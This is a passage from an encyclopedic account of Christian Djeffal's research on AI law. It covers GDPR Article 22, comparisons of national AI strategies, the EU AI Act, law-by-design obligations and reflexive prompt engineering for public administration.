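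In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar ban for all member states. The European Parliament and the Council added exceptions, which became law in a 1995 directive. During the GDPR negotiations, Parliament also wanted to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, but the final compromise kept "solely". Djeffal describes a gradual change from a flat ban to a rule that separates lawful from unlawful uses of automation.

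Lawyers have mostly argued about how far the rule reaches. They disagree about whether paragraph 1 contains a prohibition or only a right that people have to invoke. Djeffal points out that the second reading might tempt companies to break the rule and hope that nobody complains. The prohibition reading later prevailed when the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that paragraph 1 contains a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the practising lawyer Thomas Helbing, also starts from a general prohibition. Commentators also disagree about whether a decision still counts as automated if an official merely signs it, and whether favourable decisions can be "significant".

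Commentators also debate the safeguards, which they tend to treat as a list of individual rights. For example, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought that the list included a right to an explanation, while Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed.

Djeffal reads Article 22 as a law-by-design obligation rather than a fixed list of safeguards. Developers and users of a system must build legal values into it from the start. He argues that "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests" refers to every right a person has, and that the specific rights in paragraph 3 are only a minimum. He also points out that the word "measures" appears in Article 25, which requires data protection by design. In his view, nobody can write an effective list in advance, because how a system affects people depends on its technical details and its setting. An organisation must therefore find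 out which rights its system affects, weigh the possible safeguards and repeat this at each stage of development.

His example is software that selects cases for review to detect tax fraud. If it explained its choices, fraudsters could learn to avoid it, so German tax law keeps such systems secret. Djeffal suggests that independent oversight might protect people better here than an explanation. This works only if the overseers do their job, since a taxpayer whom the software wrongly flags cannot find out why. It is also doubtful whether picking a case for an official to review counts as a fully automated "decision".

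That doubt points to a limit of the whole approach, because Djeffal's design obligation, however demanding, does not apply to systems outside Article 22. *When is a decision automated?*, an article on migration and asylum procedures, criticises legal definitions for failing to capture the many systems that assist officials without replacing them.

Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz, Djeffal's partner in Coding Public Value, had raised a different objection in 2019, that Article 22 neglects groups and society as a whole. According to a summary of their argument on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the rule can help individuals, but the GDPR has "little to offer" on goals such as non-discrimination and participation. Djeffal replies in a footnote that they overlook the design obligation, which can include the rights of groups when a decision affects their members. This reply works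 for discrimination against an identifiable applicant, but it is weaker where the harm consists of many small effects that no single person would notice, because the text protects the rights of "the data subject".

Developers may object that they cannot tell when they have done enough. Djeffal accepts that lists of safeguards can be useful for a particular class of applications, and many organisations would probably want such a list in practice. He prefers an open standard, which recalls the "intertemporal openness" of his doctorate and similarly reduces predictability.

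Djeffal presented his reading at an Oxford seminar in June 2021. He also published a German version of the argument, *Art. 22 DSGVO als sozio-technische Gestaltungsnorm*, which links the rule more closely to Article 25 and argues that later legislation supports his reading.

### What governments promised in their AI strategies

In his earlier work, Djeffal had described strategies as one of the means of steering AI. He then worked with two political scientists in Munich to examine what these strategies contain. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) compared the AI strategies of 22 countries and the EU in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*. They started with the 51 states in the EU, the OECD or the G20, and kept those whose governments had adopted a comprehensive AI strategy by the end of 2020.

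The researchers and their assistants read the strategies and coded all 1,829 measures by hand. They sorted the measures by the resource a government uses: authority, money, organisation or information. Money was by far the most common, with 941 measures, 816 of them direct public investments. China's strategy contained the most measures, 219, and Austria's only 10.

To compare the strategies as a whole, the authors defined four types of state, which differ in how strongly the government intervenes and in whether it mainly promotes AI or controls its risks. For each type, they specified which instruments they expected to be frequent or rare. They then used fuzzy-set ideal type analysis to score how closely each strategy fitted each type, from 0 to 1. A strategy belongs to any type for which it scores above 0.5, and it can belong to several.

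| Type of state | Intervention | Main aim | Strategies above 0.5 | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial | strong | promote AI | 13 | Hungary and Japan (0.79) |
| Regulatory | strong | control risks | 13 | Indonesia (0.90) |
| Market-oriented | weak | promote AI | 8 | Russia (0.61) |
| Self-regulation-promoting | weak | control risks | 9 | Sweden (0.72) |

Ten strategies, including the German and Chinese ones, were both entrepreneurial and regulatory. Most of the market-oriented strategies also relied on self-regulation. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that the main division is between governments that intervene and those that hold back. Most of these governments planned both to promote the technology and to regulate it, although politicians often present the two as alternatives.

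The length of the documents may explain some of this pattern. To count as entrepreneurial or regulatory, a strategy needs above-average numbers of several instruments, which a short one can hardly provide. Austria, with 10 instruments, and Sweden and France, with 21 each, were all classified as market-oriented and self-regulating, although the paper notes that Austria and Sweden are usually considered active states.

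The study also measured how governments take responsibility for the social effects of AI. It distinguishes technology assessment, in which a government flags a problem for the ordinary political process, from responsible research and innovation, which involves specific steps during development. About a fifth of the measures (400) referred to responsibility, 311 of them under responsible innovation and 89 under technology assessment. Measures to safeguard rights and values made up 12.7 percent of the total, but measures to involve the people affected made up only 4.7 percent. The share of measures that referred to responsibility had little to do with the type of state, although the authors had expected market-oriented states to care less about it. The exception was a link between entrepreneurial states and plans to use AI for social goals.

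The authors name several limits. They counted measures without considering their size, so a large investment programme counts as much as a small one. The sample includes few countries of the Global South. Above all, a strategy records what a government announces, and the authors suspect that American practice is very different from the market-oriented approach in the US strategy. Russia's strategy favours self-regulation, but state-owned companies seem to have had a large role in writing it. The EU barely counted as regulatory, with a score of 0.51, but the Commission proposed the AI Act a few months after the data collection ended.

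*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2023) also analyses the content of national strategies, but distinguishes three roles of the state: development, control and promotion.

### Red lines for AI

Djeffal discussed the Commission's draft of the AI Act in an interview dated 19 June 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the law. He supported the draft's basic approach, which was to ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk uses strictly and require transparency for certain others. He thought every alternative was worse. But the draft defined high risk mainly through a list of uses, such as hiring staff or grading pupils, and he wanted the legislature to add abstract criteria. Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023) reprints the interview with the views of six other contributors.

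Djeffal said AI could already do so much that there had to be red lines, but he called a ban the last resort, justified only where nobody could expect a legitimate use of the system. Even for social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour, he wanted lawmakers to define the forbidden situations precisely. He predicted that technical progress would make the article on bans outdated sooner than any other part of the law.

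Two of the other contributors were more willing to prohibit AI systems. Armand Zorn, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, called bans on certain systems, such as social scoring, indispensable. Walter Peissl, of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, suggested moratoria on AI systems with far-reaching social consequences until people could understand and control them. A powerful but opaque system with obvious benefits would pass Djeffal's test, which is whether a system has any legitimate use, but fail Peissl's, which is whether anyone understands how it works.

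Djeffal criticized the draft for its lack of participation. He called it a mistake to believe that companies, their compliance departments and testing bodies such as the TÜV could grasp the social significance of new systems on their own. He wanted users and citizens to help identify and deal with risks, which was also the aim of REMODE. He admitted that compliance takes effort that start-ups can often hardly spare, and he proposed making legal advice part of start-up funding. Clear duties could also help start-ups by limiting their liability if they follow the rules. Marlies Temper and her colleagues at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences were more worried, and expected the costs and the fear of penalties to be a serious obstacle for innovative firms.

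Djeffal thought it would go too far to regulate a specific technology and prescribe how developers should build it. He saw the draft's strength in its focus on processes, which enable people to take responsibility for what they develop.

The final AI Act of 2024 followed this advice only in part. It still relies on a list of high-risk uses, although it now has criteria for exempting systems that pose no significant risk. It does not oblige developers to involve users or citizens in risk management. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models presumes a "systemic risk" when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that depends on the technology regardless of how people use the model.

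## Research in 2025 and 2026 on law by design and generative AI

Djeffal argued in his article on Article 22 of the GDPR that developers have to build legal values into a system from the start. Since 2025 he has extended this argument to European technology law as a whole and to the instructions people give to generative AI.

TUM divides his research into three areas. The law of digitization concerns how regulation can both protect and promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Legal design includes law by design, the approach he takes in his GDPR article. The third, normativity and technology, is theoretical and deals with how technology and social norms shape each other.

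### A lab and a center

Djeffal's group runs its practical experiments in the Constitutional Design Lab. The Technical University of Munich says that society is developing AI and quantum computing quickly while its laws and institutions run on an outdated "operating system", and that the lab designs upgrades for it. The image suits forms and procedures better than constitutions, because an authority can try out a new form within weeks, while only a legislature can amend a constitution. The university's description gives no example of an upgrade that an authority has adopted.

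Djeffal also directs the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), the University of Augsburg and the Munich School of Philosophy founded it on 3 February 2022 to bring philosophy, ethics and social science into the development of AI. According to the University of Augsburg's *„Center for Responsible AI Technologies“ gegründet* (2022), a Bavarian technology programme funds the center, and each founder created a new professorship. TUM's professorship covers the ethics of AI in neuroscience, and Augsburg's covers cybersecurity and safety-critical systems. TUM's *New center investigates and develops responsible AI innovations* quotes a warning against treating philosophy and social science as a "repair shop after the fact".

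TUM calls Djeffal the center's director, while the conference organiser DLD, on its page about Benjamin Rathgeber, calls this philosopher of technology at the Munich School of Philosophy a co-director. The two men probably share the post.

### What makes a rule a law by design obligation

Djeffal's main article of this period is *Law by design obligations*, which TUM lists in the November 2025 volume of *Computer Law & Security Review*. The work dates back at least to his 2024 abstract of the same title.

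Djeffal defines a law by design obligation as one that requires people to pursue legal goals when they create and develop a technology, throughout its lifecycle, and leaves them some discretion over how to do so. A rule that limits electric scooters to a fixed top speed concerns their design but falls outside the definition because it leaves almost no discretion. A duty to make scooters safe for pedestrians would fall within it.

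Such obligations began in the data protection law of the 1970s and at first mainly covered data protection and security. Djeffal now finds 45 design goals in European legislation and takes this growth as a sign that the obligations have become more important. The count shows how popular the instrument is with lawmakers, but not whether products have changed. It also depends on how narrowly each goal is defined, since security and cybersecurity could count as one goal or two.

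A typical obligation in the AI Act is Article 15, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers of software that ranks job applicants, for example, must first decide what "accurate" means, because the Act leaves that decision to them. They could test whether the software picks the people whom recruiters invited in the past or those who later did the job well. Past invitations are easier to measure, but software trained on them may copy the recruiters' prejudices.

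Djeffal identifies five sets of choices that lawmakers face when they write such an obligation. The AI Act deals with them as follows.

| Choice | What lawmakers decide | The accuracy duty for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | whom the duty covers, and above what threshold | The Act lists recruitment as high-risk. Its exemption for systems without significant risk does not cover software that profiles people. |
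| Goals | how detailed the goals are, and how they may conflict | The level must be "appropriate", without a fixed percentage. A separate article demands transparency, which can conflict with accuracy. |
| Procedure | how developers assess risks and choose proportionate measures | The provider must manage risks continuously and repeat the assessment during the system's life. |
| Shared knowledge | how organisations learn, alone and from each other | The Commission is to encourage common benchmarks and methods of measurement. |
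| Accountability | how others can check compliance | The provider must document the system and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Authorities can impose fines. |

The same law contains many other duties of this kind. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, cites built-in human oversight and log-keeping as examples from the Commission's proposal.

According to Djeffal, four features distinguish these obligations from traditional regulation. They set goals, so developers have to apply a legal principle to a particular setting. They also extend the influence of law over time, because the law applies before harm occurs, adapts faster to new technology and covers a product throughout its life. They cross disciplines and economic sectors, so lawyers and engineers have to talk to each other. Finally, they turn the separate compliance efforts of many companies into collective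 learning.

The claim about collective learning is the most optimistic, because a company that finds a cheap way to make its software fairer may prefer to keep the method from its competitors. The law then has to give the company a reason to share it.

### Almada's objection

Almada (2023) had already criticized the discretion that Djeffal includes in his definition, arguing in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* that by-design rules give software designers the power to make rules.

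These rules oblige a designer to build a legal requirement into a system, which then constrains everyone who uses it. To do this, the designer has to interpret the law. Marco Almada, a legal scholar at the European University Institute in Florence, also uses the accuracy duty as an example, as worded in the draft AI Act. One designer may build the most accurate system possible, while another builds one that is just accurate enough but easier to understand. Both comply with the law, but each settles a conflict of values for people who had no say in it.

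The designer's reading can also become entrenched. A court can give a legal text a new meaning without changing its words, which was the subject of Djeffal's doctorate. Software keeps applying the old reading until someone changes the code. Banks, hospitals and public authorities find their systems hard to replace, and the people who understood an old system may have retired or died. Almada also discusses a platform that must automatically remove hate speech. A society's view of which jokes or protests are acceptable can change while the filter stays the same.

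Djeffal's account partly answers the point about entrenchment. An obligation that lasts for the whole lifecycle gives developers a reason to revisit their reading of the law, and repeated assessments give them chances to notice that it is out of date. Almada proposes similar remedies, including quality management, recalls, and modular software in which designers can change one part without altering the rest. But updating a system can still be hard, especially when it relies on another company's components. The AI Act of 2024 even gives some providers a reason to leave old products alone, because most high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties started come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

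Djeffal's account is weaker on the transfer of power, because documentation and enforcement let an authority correct a designer's choice afterwards but give the people affected no part in making it. Lawmakers could narrow this gap with by-design rules that require the participation Djeffal called for in his 2023 interview.

For *Prototyping Compliance* (2025), Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam held a workshop with nine professional designers on the Digital Services Act's rules for reporting illegal content to a platform. They describe designers as mediators between abstract legal requirements and what users experience. This is some evidence for Almada's premise that designers interpret the law, although a workshop of nine people cannot show how much their interpretations would differ in practice.

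### Five components of responsible prompting

An organisation that uses another company's language model can rarely redesign the model, but it can choose the instructions, or prompts, it gives. In *Reflexive Prompt Engineering*, Djeffal (2025) treats these prompts as a further opportunity to build in legal and ethical values. The paper, published in June 2025 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, presents a framework with five components: prompt design, system selection, system configuration, performance evaluation and prompt management.

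An invented case shows how they fit together. A town wants a language model to draft letters to people whose applications for housing benefit it has refused. An official might start with the prompt "Write a friendly letter explaining that we have refused the application." The model could then invent a reason or leave out the right to object. A better prompt would be:

> Explain the attached decision to the applicant in plain language. Use only the reasons and legal provisions it contains. State how and by when the applicant can object. If a reason is missing, say so and do not supply one.

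This is prompt design. For system selection, the town compares models, for example on how well they write in the applicants' languages and whether the provider stores personal data. Configuration covers settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A low temperature makes similar cases more likely to receive similar letters. To evaluate performance, officials can run the prompt on old decisions and check whether the letters change when only the applicant's name is changed. Prompt management means recording each version of the prompt and testing it again when the provider updates the model.

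In research on responsible innovation, "reflexive" describes people who examine their own aims and assumptions as they work. In the example, officials would ask what the letter is for as well as whether it reads well. A warm tone might please applicants but make them less likely to object to a wrong decision. Djeffal wants to combine technical precision with this attention to social effects, and connects the framework to "Responsibility by Design", the principle of addressing ethical questions during implementation rather than afterwards.

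The paper is conceptual. Djeffal draws on existing evidence and examples from practice, which can make the framework plausible but cannot show that people who follow it get fairer results than people who simply write careful prompts. *Responsible Prompting Recommendation* comes closer to testing this. The researchers interviewed 10 IT professionals, built a tool that recommends changes to prompts, and observed how IT professionals used it in 20 sessions.

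An organisation may not be able to solve every problem of prompt management alone. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) deals with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything. Its proposals include common standards for design, disclosure and evaluation, databases of harmful incidents, and independent audits. The case for outside auditors is that companies have mixed incentives about disclosing their prompts and may not see all the harm they cause. The housing office could also miss harm, since it would hardly notice the applicants who gave up after reading a misleading letter.

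### Germani and Spitale's principles

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) focuses on the person writing the prompt and distinguishes two ways of using a model. In "knowledge generation", the user asks a question and treats the model as the authority. In "knowledge injection", the user supplies evidence, or has the system retrieve it from sources that people can check, and the model puts it into words. A doctor might give the model the evidence on a treatment and ask for an explanation that patients can understand. The better prompt for the housing letter works the same way, since it ties the model to the attached decision.

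Prompts also carry values. Someone who asks for an "objective analysis" demonstrating that stricter migration controls improve social cohesion has already chosen the conclusion. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale propose five principles:

- Epistemic humility: users allow for the possibility that their own assumptions are wrong.
- Uncertainty: they ask the model to separate established findings from speculation and to point out where the evidence fits several conclusions.
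- Source sensitivity: they ask what a claim rests on and check the references themselves, because models can invent or misread them.
- No deceptive framing: they do not use roles to create false authority. Telling a model to "act as a cardiologist" does not give it a cardiologist's expertise.
- Suitable tasks: they use models for work such as summarising and brainstorming, and leave fact-checking and important decisions to people.

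Djeffal's components describe what an organisation has to manage and these principles describe how a responsible user thinks, so the town would need both. A single official cannot choose a model or store old prompts, and a well-organised prompt library is of little use if nobody checks what the letters say. The principles also take time to apply. An official who drafts a hundred letters a day may be unable to question the assumptions behind each one, so the office would have to settle some of these questions in advance.

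Djeffal differs more from Germani and Spitale in his expectations. He emphasises that organisations can adjust a model's output without changing the model itself. Germani and Spitale stress that no prompt can fully compensate for biased training data or guarantee a true answer, and that some applications remain unethical however good the prompt is. Djeffal's framework can accommodate part of this, because organisations can reject a biased model during system selection. But none of its five components covers the decision not to use a model at all, so that decision depends on how seriously people take the word "reflexive".

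### Language models and legal texts in town halls

Djeffal returned to AI in public administration in a 2025 report for the NEGZ, *Große Sprachmodelle in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("Large language models in public administration"), which he wrote with Philipp Mehl. His 2018 work had described chatbots in German authorities as still mostly trials. By December 2025, ÖFIT, a research centre for public-sector IT, could compare seven systems that offer language models to federal, state and local authorities. In *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (2025), it found that the systems resemble each other and examined whether authorities could share them.

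Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI für die Verwaltung?* (2025) argues that in many cases authorities don't need such systems because much simpler solutions exist. Authorities could store information as data instead of in documents, and use rule-based programs. For example, if a town keeps its fees in a database, software can look up the right one, whereas a language model may generate a wrong one. Wikimedia Deutschland does see a modest role for generative AI in supporting human intelligence.

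Djeffal leads a project on the legal texts themselves with J. Becker and Hendrik Scholta, an information systems researcher in Münster. It is part of a research group funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) on the "digital mid-sized town of the future". These towns usually have between 20,000 and 100,000 inhabitants, according to the University of Münster's *Die digitale Mittelstadt der Zukunft*, and the group focuses mainly on those outside metropolitan regions.

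The project studies how municipalities carry out statutes, which is what "law enforcement" means in its English title. When a legislature creates a new public service, many authorities separately read the same law to work out which fields a form needs and how to organise the procedure. The researchers are developing a partly automated method based on reference models, which are standard templates that a town can adapt. The University of Münster's *Efficient and identity-enhancing law enforcement in the municipality of a mid-sized town* lists two aims, less duplicated work and more room for a town to express its own identity.

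These aims can conflict. Almada's objection applies here too, because a shared template spreads one reading of a statute, along with any error in it, to many town halls. How well the method works will depend partly on whether officials can recognise and change the legal choices in a template. TUM dates the project from February 2023 to February 2028. Münster lists its own part as January 2023 to July 2024, in the first funding period.

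### Supervising AI

In 2025 Djeffal also wrote the commentary on Articles 74 to 84 of the AI Act for *BeckOK KI-Recht*, a German reference work edited by Jens Schefzig and Robert Kilian. Such commentaries explain a law article by article, and German judges and lawyers use them regularly.

The eleven articles regulate how authorities supervise AI systems on the market. National authorities can demand documents and data from providers and, under strict conditions, source code. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also examine whether a provider wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Other provisions cover tests under real conditions, confidentiality, and disputes between member states over a measure.

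Article 82 matters for the debate about designers' discretion because it allows an authority to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The makers of the hiring software could therefore choose a defensible measure of accuracy and still have to change the product.

Under the Act's original timetable, the confidentiality rules were to apply from 2 August 2025 and the other ten articles from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. Authorities would then have supervisory powers before many of the duties they are supposed to enforce take effect.

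AI4POL is a research project that runs from January 2025 to December 2027. Tilburg University leads it, and Djeffal is a co-principal investigator at TUM. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the researchers are studying how data science and AI can help authorities enforce the AI Act, the Data Act, the Digital Markets Act and consumer law, with a focus on financial services. IEAI's *AI4POL* (2025) puts the budget at €3 million and describes two tasks for the IEAI team, which are to help the public understand complex digital rules and give feedback on them, and to help EU policymakers recognise risks from high-risk AI developed outside Europe.

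Djeffal's earlier point about training officials to question automated results also applies to regulators, who could otherwise pursue the wrong companies and overlook others.

### Legal design and the Council of Europe's convention

Djeffal's chapter *From the AI Act to responsible innovation: The potential of legal design research* appeared in a 2026 book on the ethics of AI in biomedical engineering. Its title recalls the contrast in his RechTech project between advice on compliance and advice on innovation. He gave two talks on legal design in December 2025, one on making law understandable, and another in June 2026 on law, design and democracy.

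On 9 October 2026, Djeffal spoke about international standards for AI and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, which is separate from the EU and also produced the European Convention on Human Rights, opened the AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges states to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them considerable freedom in how to do so, whereas the EU's AI Act places detailed duties directly on companies. Because the convention is a treaty, the rules of interpretation that Djeffal examined in his doctorate apply to it. States and courts may have to decide whether its general definition of an AI system covers technologies that the drafters did not foresee.
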